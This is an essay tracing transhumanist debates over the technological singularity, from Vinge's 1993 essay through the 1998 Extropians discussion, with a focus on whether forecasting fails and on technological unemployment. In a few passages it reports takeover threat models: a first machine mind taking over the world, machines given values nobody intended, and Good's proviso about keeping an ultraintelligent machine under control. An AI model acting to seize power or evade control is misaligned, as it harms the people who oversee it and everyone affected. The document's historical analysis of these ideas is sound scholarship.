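# The technological singularity as a limit on prediction: transhumanist debates about forecasting and work, 1993–2008, and later AI forecasts

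## The transhumanists and the idea of the singularity

The technological singularity is the expected transition when intelligence greater than human appears, in a machine or an enhanced human. Much of the early argument about it was among transhumanists, who favour using technology to extend human lifespan, intelligence and other capacities beyond their present limits. Through the 1990s and 2000s they argued, mostly by email, about when the transition would come, how fast it would happen and what would follow. Some believed it would also bring a prediction horizon, a date after which people today cannot foresee or understand events.

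That last belief matters to anyone worried about jobs. If nobody can say anything useful about the world after some date, forecasts of mass unemployment or of plenty after that date are useless. Some transhumanists reasoned this way about automation. Others thought the reasoning was bad and kept forecasting how machines would affect work and wages.

### The idea before 1993

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, as 1/x does at zero. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to history in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), a memoir of his friend, who was one of the founders of computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark is one sentence in a long obituary,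 in Ulam's own wording, and it does not mention thinking machines. A page later, Ulam wrote that von Neumann had correctly guessed most of the events of the Second World War but had wrongly expected another calamity almost immediately after it.

Machine intelligence became part of the idea of the singularity in 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

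Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used Ulam's word for the change that Good's kind of machine would bring. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls his short piece in the magazine *Omni* for January 1983 his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The entry for *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes its key passage. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then pass through a change as "impenetrable" as the inside of a black hole. He complained partly as a novelist, because an author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

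In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge said the results of the singularity would be "in some sense unknowable" because the creative impetus would no longer come from people once machines were equivalent to humans. He thought von Neumann, by contrast, had meant ordinary technical progress going very fast. Vinge had already written in his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity* that without superhuman minds there would only be a "glut of technical riches".

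### Self-improvement, takeoff and uploads

Good's argument gives a reason to expect each machine to design a better one, but not to expect that it will do so quickly. Later writers used the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that improves its own design, with each improvement making the next one easier. How quickly such an AI improves depends on how much easier each improvement makes the next.

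Suppose a machine takes a year to redesign itself, and each redesign doubles its speed at design work. If every redesign is equally difficult, the second takes six months, the third takes three months, and the whole endless series fits inside two years. If each redesign is twice as difficult as the last, every one takes a full year. If the difficulty triples each time, each redesign takes longer than the one before, even though the machine keeps getting faster. So the pace depends on how quickly the problems get harder compared with how quickly the designer improves, and nobody could measure that before such a machine existed.

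People who expected the first pattern spoke of a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman within hours to months. A soft takeoff takes years to decades. The difference matters for work because a takeoff lasting a decade would leave time for layoffs, elections and new laws, while one lasting hours would not. Hughes (2013), in *Transhumanism, Technoprogressivism and Singularitarianism*, wrote that he and his left-leaning colleagues thought people overestimated the hard takeoff because of a quasi-religious belief in a sudden break. That belief may explain why some people found the idea attractive, but it is not evidence about how hard the redesigns are.

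Superhuman intelligence might also start from an upload, a human mind copied into a computer. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, describes the process in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). Researchers would scan a particular brain in enough detail, perhaps by slicing it thinly and putting the slices under powerful microscopes. They would then reconstruct its network of neurons from the scan, combine this with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and run the whole thing on a very powerful computer. If it worked, the person's memory and personality would exist as software, which an owner could speed up or duplicate. Transhumanists disagreed over whether the upload would be conscious and whether the original person would have survived. An economist can set both questions aside at first, because an upload that can do a job would compete for it whatever the answers.

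### The lists and the organisations

The first of these communities was the Extropians. Max More, a British philosophy student who had moved to California, and his fellow student T. O. Morrow launched the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, using the title to mean the opposite of entropy. The Extropians email list followed in 1991 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. The in-person gatherings were small. More (1998), in *Extropy Institute*, counted 165 people at the third conference, in San Jose in August 1997. Hughes (2002), in *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, estimated that the email list and its regional and topical offshoots had thousands of subscribers over the first decade, and noted that most of them had never met another Extropian.

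Its politics were libertarian. One of its founding principles was "spontaneous order", the idea that free markets and voluntary arrangements organise society better than a state does, and the Ottawa Citizen (1995) named the novelist Ayn Rand and the economist Friedrich Hayek among the group's influences. By 2000 More had replaced this principle with a milder "open society" and argued that extropianism was compatible with several kinds of liberal order. Members' politics seem to have changed less. Hughes reported that in a poll of list participants in early 2002, 56% chose "libertarian" or "anarchist/self-governance" as their politics. More than 80% were men and over half were under thirty.

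Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) in early 1998 to include transhumanists of all political views and to look more respectable to academics. It had about 1,500 basic members in 2002, 3,000 by 2005 and 5,000 in 2007, and renamed itself Humanity+ in 2009. Its founding documents allowed a role for the state. In its FAQ, which Hughes quotes at length, the association conceded that new technologies might widen inequality. It recommended that a society that found this unacceptable keep the technology legal and redistribute wealth through taxes and free services.

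Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young and prolific contributor to the Extropians list, wanted something narrower. In September 1999 he asked the list, in *History of ExI and Foresight?* (Yudkowsky, 1999), how the Extropy Institute and similar bodies had found their funders and volunteers. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence followed in 2000. Soon afterwards he started SL4, an email list for people who already took the singularity seriously and did not want to argue the basics again. (The letters stand for "shock level four", the top of his scale of how strange a future a person could consider calmly.) From 2006 the institute also held Singularity Summits, public conferences that drew technologists and investors from well outside the lists. The institute's main backer was the investor Peter Thiel, a libertarian. An unsigned comment under Hughes (2008), *Libertopian Doublethink on the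 Singularity*, described the singularity believers of the San Francisco Bay Area as "overwhelmingly libertarian", which fits the rest of the record, though it is one anonymous person's impression.

The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank that Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes set up in 2004, stood on the left. Its writers called themselves technoprogressives and wanted the same technologies as the Extropians, but with public regulation and wide access. Hughes wrote much of the history of these groups and was also a party to their dispute. He ran the WTA for years and, as he told the Extropians' successor list in *Politics of the WTA* (Hughes, 2006), had belonged to the Democratic Socialists of America since 1980.

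He posted that message to rebut a charge that the WTA was a socialist organisation, and it contains the best figures on the movement's politics. In member surveys, 23% identified as some kind of libertarian in 2003 and 22% in 2005, counting "European liberals", whom he put in that group. Socialists of all kinds made up 14% and then 17%. Adding progressives, greens, social democrats, American-style liberals and radicals brings the left to 35% and 38%. Six years later, in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, Hughes (2012) wrote that left-wingers had outnumbered conservatives and libertarians two to one across the surveys of 2003, 2005 and 2007. In his own table, the left led by 35% to 27% in 2003 and by 38% to 24% in 2005, which is less than two to one unless one stops counting European liberals as libertarians.

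### Two claims in one word

Vinge made two separate claims in his 1983 paragraph. The first is that superhuman intelligence will arrive by some date, and the second is that nobody can say anything useful about what comes after. He combined them again in a 1995 *Wired* interview, kept by Elon University, where he explained that he used the word "singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Because the name includes the second claim, people who come to believe that such machines are on the way can easily feel obliged to also believe that what follows is unknowable.

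The arrival of superhuman intelligence and the failure of prediction are independent, because either could happen without the other. If a company started renting out a program on 1 January 2030 that did any desk job better than any human for a dollar an hour, superhuman intelligence of a sort would have arrived. A bookkeeper earning thirty dollars an hour would have no idea what the program would discover in physics, but she could still make a meaningful forecast about her own job, since her employer would have a strong reason to stop paying her thirty dollars. She could be wrong, perhaps because the law requires a human signature. A plague that killed a third of the world's people in 2030 would make economic forecasts from 2025 useless, even if nobody ever built a superhuman intelligence.

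The phrase "completely unknowable" also obscures degrees of ignorance. A weak chess player who cannot predict a grandmaster's next move can still predict quite well who will win.

The Singularity Institute held the first claim without the second, at least in the second's strict form. According to Hughes's summary in *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics, Suffering, Virtue* (2007), its researchers expected the first machine mind to take over the world, and expected it to ignore people or compete with them for resources unless its makers had built in friendliness from the start. The institute's reason for existing depended on these forecasts of what would happen after the singularity.

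Hughes still thought the belief encouraged neglect of the present. He compared its holders to religious millennialists who see no reason to plough their fields because they think only the coming event can solve human problems. By his account, the institute's researchers replied that medieval believers were never in danger of fire falling from the sky, whereas dangerous technology is real. Hughes granted that this point was important but said the psychological likeness remained. He may have been right, but the likeness does not show whether the belief is true. The charge of neglect also needs checking against what individual people wrote about specific problems, including unemployment.

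### Essays, archives and surveys

Such a check relies on essays, archived list posts and accounts of conferences, all by people who chose to write. When the economist Robin Hanson organised a debate on Vinge's idea in 1998, he invited 34 people. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) records that 13 of them sent comments.

The list archives, by contrast, are hard to use because they are so large. One folder of the *Extropians* archive, from August 2000, holds 1,633 messages, about fifty a day. Going by the index, members were discussing soy safety, gun laws, golden rice and the loss of the submarine *Kursk*. Only three subject lines name the singularity; one of these concerns a camp at the Burning Man festival and another something in "Oz". Subject lines are, however, a poor guide to what people end up arguing about. The dates also need care, because the archive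 was compiled in 2003 but the messages in this folder are stamped from July 1996 to February 2036.

When a critic asked about the social effects of robots, Hans Moravec, a roboticist who gave the keynote at the first Extropian conference, called those effects "largely irrelevant", since people would be left behind like a spent rocket stage. Hughes took the remark from an article by Ben Goertzel and used it to show how Extropians thought. The remark gives only part of Moravec's view. It seems to use the singularity as an excuse, but in his book *Robot* he also proposed extending Social Security to everyone once robots had taken the jobs, as Hughes pointed out in 2008. We can't infer from either view what the silent subscribers thought.

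The few surveys of transhumanists' views all relied on volunteers. In the 2002 poll of the Extropians list, the average respondent expected the next breakthrough that would "radically reshape the future of humanity" in 2017, while 21% expected no such event, only steady acceleration across all fields. Respondents could count a medical advance or nanotechnology as a breakthrough, so the question covered more than Vinge's singularity. The WTA's surveys of the mid-2000s drew more than 1,100 responses. Hughes's list of the ten statements on which members most agreed does not mention a singularity. It includes a right to enhance oneself (95%) and a willingness to consider uploading if it were the only way to continue as a conscious person (78%).

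The association's third survey came out in January 2008. In a hostile account, *Transhumanists as Nihilists*, Reynolds (2008) reported that almost a third of respondents expected emerging technologies to cause "abrupt, cataclysmic, worldwide social change by 2040". He took "cataclysmic" to mean disastrous, but respondents may have read it as enormous. Citing the same survey, Hughes concluded that only a minority of transhumanists expected a singularity by 2050.

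Even people who accepted the label disagreed about what it meant. When the IEET polled its readers in 2013, almost half supported both transhumanism and "singularitarianism" to some extent. But only 52% of singularitarianism's supporters agreed with the statement about abrupt change by 2050, compared with 31% of everyone else. Hughes admitted that he could not tell what the supporters had in mind. None of the questions he and Reynolds reported was about whether forecasts would fail, so the number of transhumanists who believed in a prediction horizon is unknown.

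## Vinge's 1993 essay and its wall across the future

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He presented the paper in March at a symposium run by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version that winter, and one of the changes concerns jobs.

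### Four routes and a hardware trend

Vinge named four ways to reach superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and smarter than people. Large networks might wake up together with their users. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the pair counted as superhuman. Biologists might improve the brain itself. He thought the number of routes was a reason for confidence. But they are not independent, because the first three depend on better computers. In notes he added to *Technological Singularity* in 2003, he conceded that the biological route does too, indirectly. If hardware stalled, all four would slow.

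Vinge expected hardware to keep improving because it had done so steadily for decades. Getting a date from that trend also requires knowing how much computing a brain does, and nobody knew. At a workshop held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines in August 1992, most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. Some thought the biggest machines were already within a factor of a thousand. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than people assumed, which could make the gap as large as a factor of ten billion.

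If computers double in speed every eighteen months, a thousandfold gain takes ten doublings, or fifteen years, while a ten-billionfold gain takes about fifty years. So the disagreement about neurons was enough to move the date from 2007 to the 2040s. Vinge thought the larger gap might prevent a singularity. In that case, engineers would be unable to automate the design work needed to improve hardware further, so its performance would level off in the early 2000s.

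Software was the other problem. Vinge expected many false starts, so he thought machines would wake up only once their hardware was well beyond the brain's. In his 2003 notes he called software the strongest argument against the singularity, and offered a half-joking law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware. Each doubling of hardware would then add the same fixed amount to what software could do, so exponential progress in hardware would produce only linear progress in software. When he proposed the law in 1998, he admitted he had no way to measure effectiveness. He thought such a world would be bleak for programmers, who would still have jobs but would have to maintain centuries of old code.

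The thirty-year estimate therefore combined a measured trend, a guess about the brain, and an allowance for software that nobody could check. Charles Platt, a fellow science-fiction writer, had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years. A forecast of "thirty years from now" can be repeated indefinitely, so Vinge gave dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

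Taken literally, this is weaker than a forecast that the singularity will happen by 2030, because he also allowed that it might never happen. He was not always so exact. He told Kelly (1995), in *Singular Visionary*, that if his ideas were true, it would happen within fifty years, which extends the limit to 2045. In his essay for the *IEEE Spectrum* special report by Zorpette and Horgan (2008), *The Singularity*, he restated the 1993 claim, saying he would be surprised if the singularity had not happened by 2030, unless a catastrophe intervened. Vinge (2010) returned to the original wording and kept the window, which now has four years left.

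### Why progress would run away

Good had argued for an intelligence explosion, and Vinge used a comparison with evolution to argue that it would probably be fast. Natural selection tests a new trait through the survival or death of the animals that have it. People can imagine a plan and reject it without trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought a mind that could do this much faster still would be as far beyond people as people are beyond other animals. He expected that developments once thought to be a million years away, if they ever happened, would probably come in the next century.

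The comparison works best for problems that can be solved by thinking alone. Even if a machine designs a new drug quickly, somebody still has to give it to patients and wait for the results. Vinge's essay does not discuss such delays, but they matter for estimating how long an economy would take to change.

Vinge called a human-like mind that runs faster "weak superhumanity" and one that is better in kind "strong superhumanity", and he did not think speed was the main difference between superhuman minds and ours. He doubted that a dog's mind would reach a single human insight in a thousand years of experience, however fast it ran. He suspected that most speculation about superintelligence concerned only the weak kind. He guessed that strongly superhuman minds would exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and might copy and merge parts of themselves until it was hard to say where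 one mind ended.

Vinge also did not think that governments could stop any of this. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else got it first. The same reasoning would apply to a law against automating ordinary jobs. It doesn't apply to taxing the gains and paying the people who lose their work, but the essay contains no such proposal.

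### What kind of wall

Vinge concluded that the singularity was a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He explained the metaphor more carefully in 1998, in his reply to comments collected by Hanson. He wrote that he had wanted the word to convey, among other things, the idea of a "wall" or "prediction horizon". He had taken the term from general relativity, and supposed that physicists had taken it from mathematics, where a singularity can be a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed. He denied that anything would become infinite, and thought the name's greatest weakness was that it suggested otherwise. He repeated the point in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (Vinge, 2005), saying that a mathematical singularity is where "some regularity property is lost" and that nothing has to go to infinity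 there.

A bouncing ball has a singularity of this mild kind. While the ball falls, a smooth curve describes its height very well. When it hits the floor, its direction reverses almost at once, and anyone who extends the curve will predict that the ball is below the floor. The model has failed, but the ball is no harder to understand than before, because somebody who knows about the floor can predict the next bounce.

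As Vinge explained it, the metaphor supports a fairly modest conclusion, that trends extrapolated from the human past will go wrong and forecasters will need a different model. "Completely unknowable", the phrase he used to Kelly in 1995, requires the further claim that no model people could build today would work after the singularity. He based that claim on the gap in intelligence. He told Kelly that the closest comparison was the rise of the human race within the animal kingdom, which animals could not have foreseen. A main issue in the 1998 debate was whether people would compare to superhuman minds as animals compare to people. Vinge said there that a milder claim, that the future would be "less knowable" than in the past, was still very credible.

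Vinge alternated between the milder claim and a stronger one. In a 2003 interview with Blaschke, *Vernor Vinge*, he said the world after the singularity was "intrinsically unknowable" to people living before it. In the 2005 talk, he called it only "less knowable/predictable than before". In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) returned to the stronger claim, describing later events as "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm".

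### From a novelist's problem to a claim about knowledge

Vinge suggested in 1993 that the first people to feel the effect of the approaching singularity were probably writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to keep their stories scientifically plausible. They "felt an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their wildest ideas millions of years ahead, but now their careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future. Even an interplanetary empire seemed to belong to a time after humans.

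This is good evidence that the writers found superhuman machines plausible and awkward. It is much weaker evidence that nobody can know anything about a world that contains them, because a novelist needs things that a forecaster can do without. Vinge said in the 2003 interview that he liked to write about interstellar empires, but "the present-day audience and I are not post-human", so realistic stories about such futures were very hard to write. He told Blaschke that authors therefore kept superhuman minds offstage so that they could still write about "human-size characters". Besides the disaster he had already suggested in 1983, his own devices included a galaxy divided into zones that limit how far progress can go.

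A biologist can forecast how quickly bacteria will cover a dish from only their growth rate and the size of the dish. But nobody could write a decent novel with bacteria as the characters, because a novelist has to supply motives and conversation that readers can follow. Forecasting wages is more like the biologist's problem, since it requires some idea of what machines can do and what they cost, but doesn't require knowing what it is like to be a machine.

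Vinge's other evidence from his work as a writer was that ideas no longer stayed ahead of events. He told Salon (1999) that when he began writing in the early 1960s, it was easy to have ideas that would not come true for twenty or thirty years. In the symposium version of the 1993 essay, he estimated that a new idea now took about eighteen months to become familiar, down from decades. He added that he might just be losing his imagination with age, and he dropped the whole remark from the revised version. But a writer whose ideas come true too soon has still predicted correctly, even if he no longer has time to sell the story.

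Vinge nevertheless speculated about what lay beyond the wall. In the 1993 essay, he wrote that human extinction was possible and might not be the worst outcome. He also forecast that a posthuman world would still have "plenty of niches" for human-level automation, inside devices or as components of larger minds, so machines would do the jobs that need human-level intelligence. Some of these workers might be very like people, though with a single-minded dedication that would put a person in a mental hospital today, and perhaps none of them would be flesh and blood.

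Vinge did the same thing in an essay for the 1996 British science-fiction convention, which he attached to his 1998 replies. He called the posthuman era "in a sense" beyond human knowing, then spent several paragraphs on what it might be like. He compared it to bacteria, which trade genes across species, and to corporations, where the losers' knowledge usually survives their defeat. He may have meant all along that people cannot foresee the future in the detail a story requires. That reading fits most of what he wrote, but not the word "completely".

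### Unemployment as a symptom

Vinge discusses jobs when he asks what people would notice as the singularity approached. He expected to see "automation replacing higher and higher level jobs". He wrote that programs for symbolic mathematics and computer-aided design already spared people most low-level drudgery, and that truly productive work was becoming the domain of "a steadily smaller and more elite fraction of humanity". In the symposium version, he wrote that with the singularity on its way, "we are seeing the predictions of *true* technological unemployment finally come true". In the revised version of *Technological Singularity*, "we are seeing" became "we will see".

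The first wording can be read as a claim that mass unemployment from machines had already begun in 1993. The second is plainly a forecast and matches the future tense of the sentences around it. Vinge did not explain the change. When he annotated the essay ten years later, he commented on the date, the tricks of science-fiction writers and software, but not on the passage about jobs.

Vinge's word "finally" was a concession that earlier predictions of technological unemployment had been wrong. He thought this time would be different because machines were taking over work that needed more and more thought. People freed from drudgery can move to more thoughtful work, but they will run out of jobs to move to if machines keep taking those over too. His remarks on human-computer teams suggest that the productive group could shrink even before that, since an employer may need fewer other people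 if tools multiply what the best can do. He believed that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test, and he worried that amplifying the intelligence of individuals would create "a rather sinister elite".

Vinge liked to treat the future as a set of scenarios, partly because each one suggests symptoms that would show it was under way. In his 1998 reply to the Swedish transhumanist Anders Sandberg, he listed two for the singularity. One was that the best research groups would no longer face crippling shortages of the scientists, engineers and business people who make growth faster. The other was "true, persistent technological unemployment", which he distinguished from "job slots moving to new sectors". Fast growth normally makes skilled people scarce, so seeing both symptoms together during a boom would be hard to explain unless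 machines were doing the work.

He also told Sandberg that differences between rich and poor countries might matter less, while something like a third world might spread through every country, "perhaps even city block by city block", causing acute social strains. He thought people who argued that progress would stop when it stopped being profitable would have to ask "just who (or what)" was receiving the return.

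Unemployment is an imperfect symptom of an approaching singularity. A long slump can also leave people without work for years, and Vinge's definition excludes unemployment caused by workers changing sectors but not unemployment caused by too little spending. Machines could also take a great many jobs without any machine being superhuman. If the transition were fast, people might still have their jobs the week before it. Vinge thought in 1998 that it would probably be extremely fast, though he hoped for a slow one, and in the 2005 talk he described a hard takeoff as one that might last less than a hundred hours and come "without obvious precursors".

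In 2007 Vinge also listed what people would see if the singularity was failing to arrive. Large projects for total automation would fail spectacularly. He noted that human flight controllers occasionally run two aircraft into each other, but a bug in a fully automatic system could bring a dozen to the same point. Customers would lose interest in faster computers that nobody could use properly, and chipmakers would slow down. In his 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* essay, he borrowed Hanson's image of the tasks only people can do as a continent that had shrunk to an archipelago by the end of the 1900s. The question was whether any of those tasks would remain beyond the ability of machines.

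Vinge, then, expected job loss before the singularity. He used the singularity as a reason to expect unemployment, and nothing in his argument makes the years before it unforeseeable. He made the same distinction in 2010, when he asked what people had learned since 1993. He thought they knew no more than before about the world after the singularity. The run-up should be "a more tractable question", and his answer to whether they had learned more about it was "maybe 'yes'".

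Vinge came closest to using the wall as an excuse in the 2007 talk, where he said his definition almost automatically made long-term thinking "an impractical thing in a Singularity future". By long-term he meant planning beyond the next fifty years. A draftsman who lost his job to a design program in 2000 would have needed an income straight away, and by Vinge's dates he might have needed it for thirty years before the singularity.

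## The 1998 Extropians debate on whether prediction fails

Five years after Vinge's essay, Hanson complained that conversations about the singularity wandered too much for anyone to test the idea. He asked his 34 invitees, himself included, to write only about Vinge's version. In *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*, Hanson (1998) told the Extropians list that August that he had set a 1,500-word limit. Vinge would reply to the 13 comments, and then anyone on the list could join a two-week discussion, which ran from 6 to 20 September.

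I. J. Good, Moravec, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long were invited to comment but didn't. Most of those who did were science-fiction writers or regulars of transhumanist circles, and Hanson was the only professional economist. *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), which More co-edited, included comments by eight of the thirteen, but not by Yudkowsky, who had defended the singularity most fiercely.

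### Two lists of meanings

Damien Broderick, an Australian writer who called the singularity "the Spike", passed on three meanings of "singularity" that he had found in Sandberg. In the "Transcension", people become more than human, by enhancement or uploading, and turn into something unknowable. The "Inflexion Point" is the moment when progress along an S-shaped curve stops accelerating and begins to slow. The "Wall" or "Prediction Horizon" is the date after which the world becomes too weird for people today to predict or understand much of it.

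The Inflexion Point is nearly the opposite of the Wall. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, writes the S-shaped curve as X′ = r(K − X)X, where X is knowledge, K is everything there is to know and r sets the pace. While X is small, knowledge grows almost exponentially. Growth is fastest when X reaches half of K, then falls toward zero. Forecasting should therefore become easier after the Inflexion Point, since less would change each year.

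Bostrom's own list had three items. "Verticality" is a time when technology develops extremely fast, "Superintelligence" is the creation of superhuman AI, and "Unpredictability" is a time beyond which "we can predict nothing", except perhaps what follows directly from physics. He thought Vinge believed all three, but could not tell whether all three were part of the definition. If the first two came true and people could still predict a good deal, Vinge might say either that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and he had misjudged it. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but he wanted an answer so that people would stop talking past one another. They continued to do so, and by 2009 Sandberg had found nine meanings in the literature. He still saw three main groups among them and credited Bostrom with noticing those groups first.

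The two lists differ on how much the singularity hides from prediction. Under the Wall, it hides "much of what is going on", while under Bostrom's Unpredictability, it hides everything except physics. One well-founded forecast about society after the singularity would refute Unpredictability but not the Wall, which allows for a few successes.

A milder horizon like this can exist without any superhuman minds. Sandberg describes a market model, published by Hamacher in 2006, in which supply and demand alternately set the price and quantity of a product. The price settles with some supply and demand curves but fluctuates chaotically with others, so that a small error in the starting figures grows exponentially. If the error doubles every month, a forecaster who measures twice as accurately gains only one more month of foresight. She may still know the range within which the price moves, even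 if she cannot predict where in that range it will be next year.

### Steering, values and physical limits

Bostrom objected to Unpredictability partly because of its consequences. If nobody can know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody can expect one action today to lead to a better result than another, so there is no reason to try to influence the outcome. This is a reason to hope the claim is false, but it does not show that it is, since we may need to know something that we cannot know. The argument is more effective against people who accept Unpredictability and also try to influence the outcome. Vinge, for example, wrote in his reply to More that a slow transition would be "ever so much safer", which he could say only if he had some idea of what might go wrong.

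Bostrom also argued that people could make some forecasts. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, he expected ordinary economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. His most ambitious idea was to forecast from values. A superintelligence with advanced technology could arrange the world to suit its values, and its builders could choose those values. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time, work out what kind of world each would produce, and expect history to settle into one of those worlds. Bostrom called this the "track hypothesis". He rejected the idea that any sufficiently clever mind would rebel in favour of a worthier goal. He thought a superintelligence could devote itself to turning the universe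 into park benches, though he found it hard to imagine why anyone would build one that did.

Such a forecast depends on the engineering. Bostrom granted that the builders might make a serious mistake and produce a machine with values nobody had intended, in which case their own values would be a poor guide to the result. Knowing the goal also doesn't always make the outcome predictable. Bostrom admitted that it might be hard to work out what a universe containing the greatest possible amount of pleasure would look like. But knowing a broad goal can still be enough to settle a practical question. For example, a bookkeeper can expect an income whether or not she keeps her job if the builders want everyone to live in comfort and they succeed, but not if they want only to enrich themselves.

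Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, thought that Vinge's word "unknowable" set the standard for prediction too high. People seldom predict anything with certainty, apart from events like tomorrow's sunrise. They make a prediction whenever they judge some possible futures more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information made it very likely.

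Nielsen added that people can rule out some futures altogether. Special relativity implies that anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, which is one reason physicists think such signals are impossible. In 1982 two groups of researchers proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. Computer scientists have proved that no ordinary computer can efficiently solve Succinct Circuit Value, which asks for the output of a circuit that may be far too large to write out. A superintelligence would face these limits too. Nielsen's examples show that people can learn what a future technology cannot do long before anyone knows how to build it.

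They also have little to do with wages. Nielsen wasn't sure people could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would evolve, because forecasting them is hard enough in existing society. His standard for prediction is also very easy to meet. A prediction that bread will probably still cost something in 2050 would meet it, but would be of no use to a baker.

Another reason Nielsen expected parts of human life to stay predictable was that very intelligent beings may not want to run everything. The physicist Richard Feynman, for example, never stood for president. Bacteria and people can each be called the Earth's dominant species, depending on what one means by dominant. Superintelligent machines might likewise occupy some niche that people don't use and leave the rest alone. Vinge found this plausible and suggested that they might prefer the surface of a neutron star,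 but he worried that "second and third rate superhumans" would stay behind. Those are the ones that would matter to people with jobs, since a machine could do the accounts more cheaply than a person without wanting power.

### Insects, goldfish and general reasoning

Vinge argued for unknowability mainly by comparison with animals. Hal Finney, a programmer who had not sent a comment when Hanson invited him to, examined the comparison on the list on 7 September. People say that posthumans would be to humans as humans are to insects, and conclude that humans could not understand posthumans at all. Finney replied that insects don't understand anything in the human sense, so the fair test is whether their simple model of the world works when people are in it. He thought it works reasonably well. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, which is correct because some people do try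 to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have lived off people for thousands of years without knowing what people think. Humans might similarly predict the simpler parts of posthuman behaviour while missing nearly everything else.

This comparison is weak because insects did not forecast anything. Their responses to large animals evolved over a very long time, as insects that responded badly were killed. A butterfly that flees from a hand has no defence against a farmer who ploughs up its meadow, because its ancestors never met one. The cockroach is also a favourable example, since it is one of the species that did well. A weaker form of Finney's point still holds. Even a very limited creature can be right about some of what a far cleverer one will do, though it may be wrong about actions that would kill it.

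Hanson rejected the comparison because he did not think intelligence was a single scale on which each creature is baffled by those slightly above it. He saw a sharp difference between minds that can reason in general terms and minds that can't, and he put people in the first group. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly about anything. Language lets humans think abstractly, and even some very stupid computer programs can do so, taking in almost any idea if somebody explains it in enough detail. He thought a general reasoner was limited by its knowledge, memory and speed.

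Hanson had tried out the idea on the list that summer. In *Incomprehensible Minds*, Hanson (1998) argued that the sciences of the mind already have concepts for describing a whole "zoo of possible minds", and that researchers could work out which of these would be useful to build and which would outcompete the others. If a superintelligence were incomprehensible, all those sciences would have to have missed the important concepts, and minds nobody can imagine would have to arrive before even half of the minds we can describe. Hanson saw no reason to believe that. He thought the ability to predict fades into a "fog of possibilities", as it always has, and that the sensible response is to try to see further.

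Damien Sullivan, a younger member of the list, made the same point in terms of computing. A general-purpose computer can run any program that another one can, given enough time and memory. He argued that if people can reason in a similarly general way, a superhuman mind would differ from a human one as a new computer differs from an old one, rather than as a computer differs from a wristwatch. He admitted that he might never find out if he was wrong.

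These arguments support the claim that people could understand a superhuman mind more than the claim that they could predict it. Hanson noted how much people had learned about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work. That shows how quickly people can learn a new concept once somebody has thought of it, but nobody in 1900 could have used the concept in a forecast. An unnamed participant in the July thread *Re: The Singularity* accepted that detailed understanding might be out of date by the time it came, like an old computer working on codes that a much newer one changes every day. Nielsen, who sided with Hanson, also warned that understanding something does not necessarily make it predictable.

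The same participant remarked that people in 1798 could not have predicted 1898 either. This supports Hanson's comparison to fog, since it makes the singularity another case of a familiar problem. But faster change shortens the time over which anyone can forecast. If a forecaster can usually foresee about twenty years of ordinary change, she can see only about ten weeks ahead when change is a hundred times faster. Her methods are as good as before, but they cover so little calendar time that the fog looks much like a wall.

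### One-time gains, faster growth and More's Surge

Hanson also concluded that the real disagreement was about speed. On 7 September he wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman minds, and a world very hard to picture, would come if humanity's descendants kept improving their technology for another billion years. Vinge expected superhuman minds within decades and the unimaginable world a few years after that. Hanson read him as claiming that progress speeds up as the processors behind it get faster. He objected that progress had become far faster between a hundred thousand years ago and about a century ago, although the processors behind it were human brains, which had not changed speed. Over the last century, he added, computers had become enormously faster, but progress had not sped up much.

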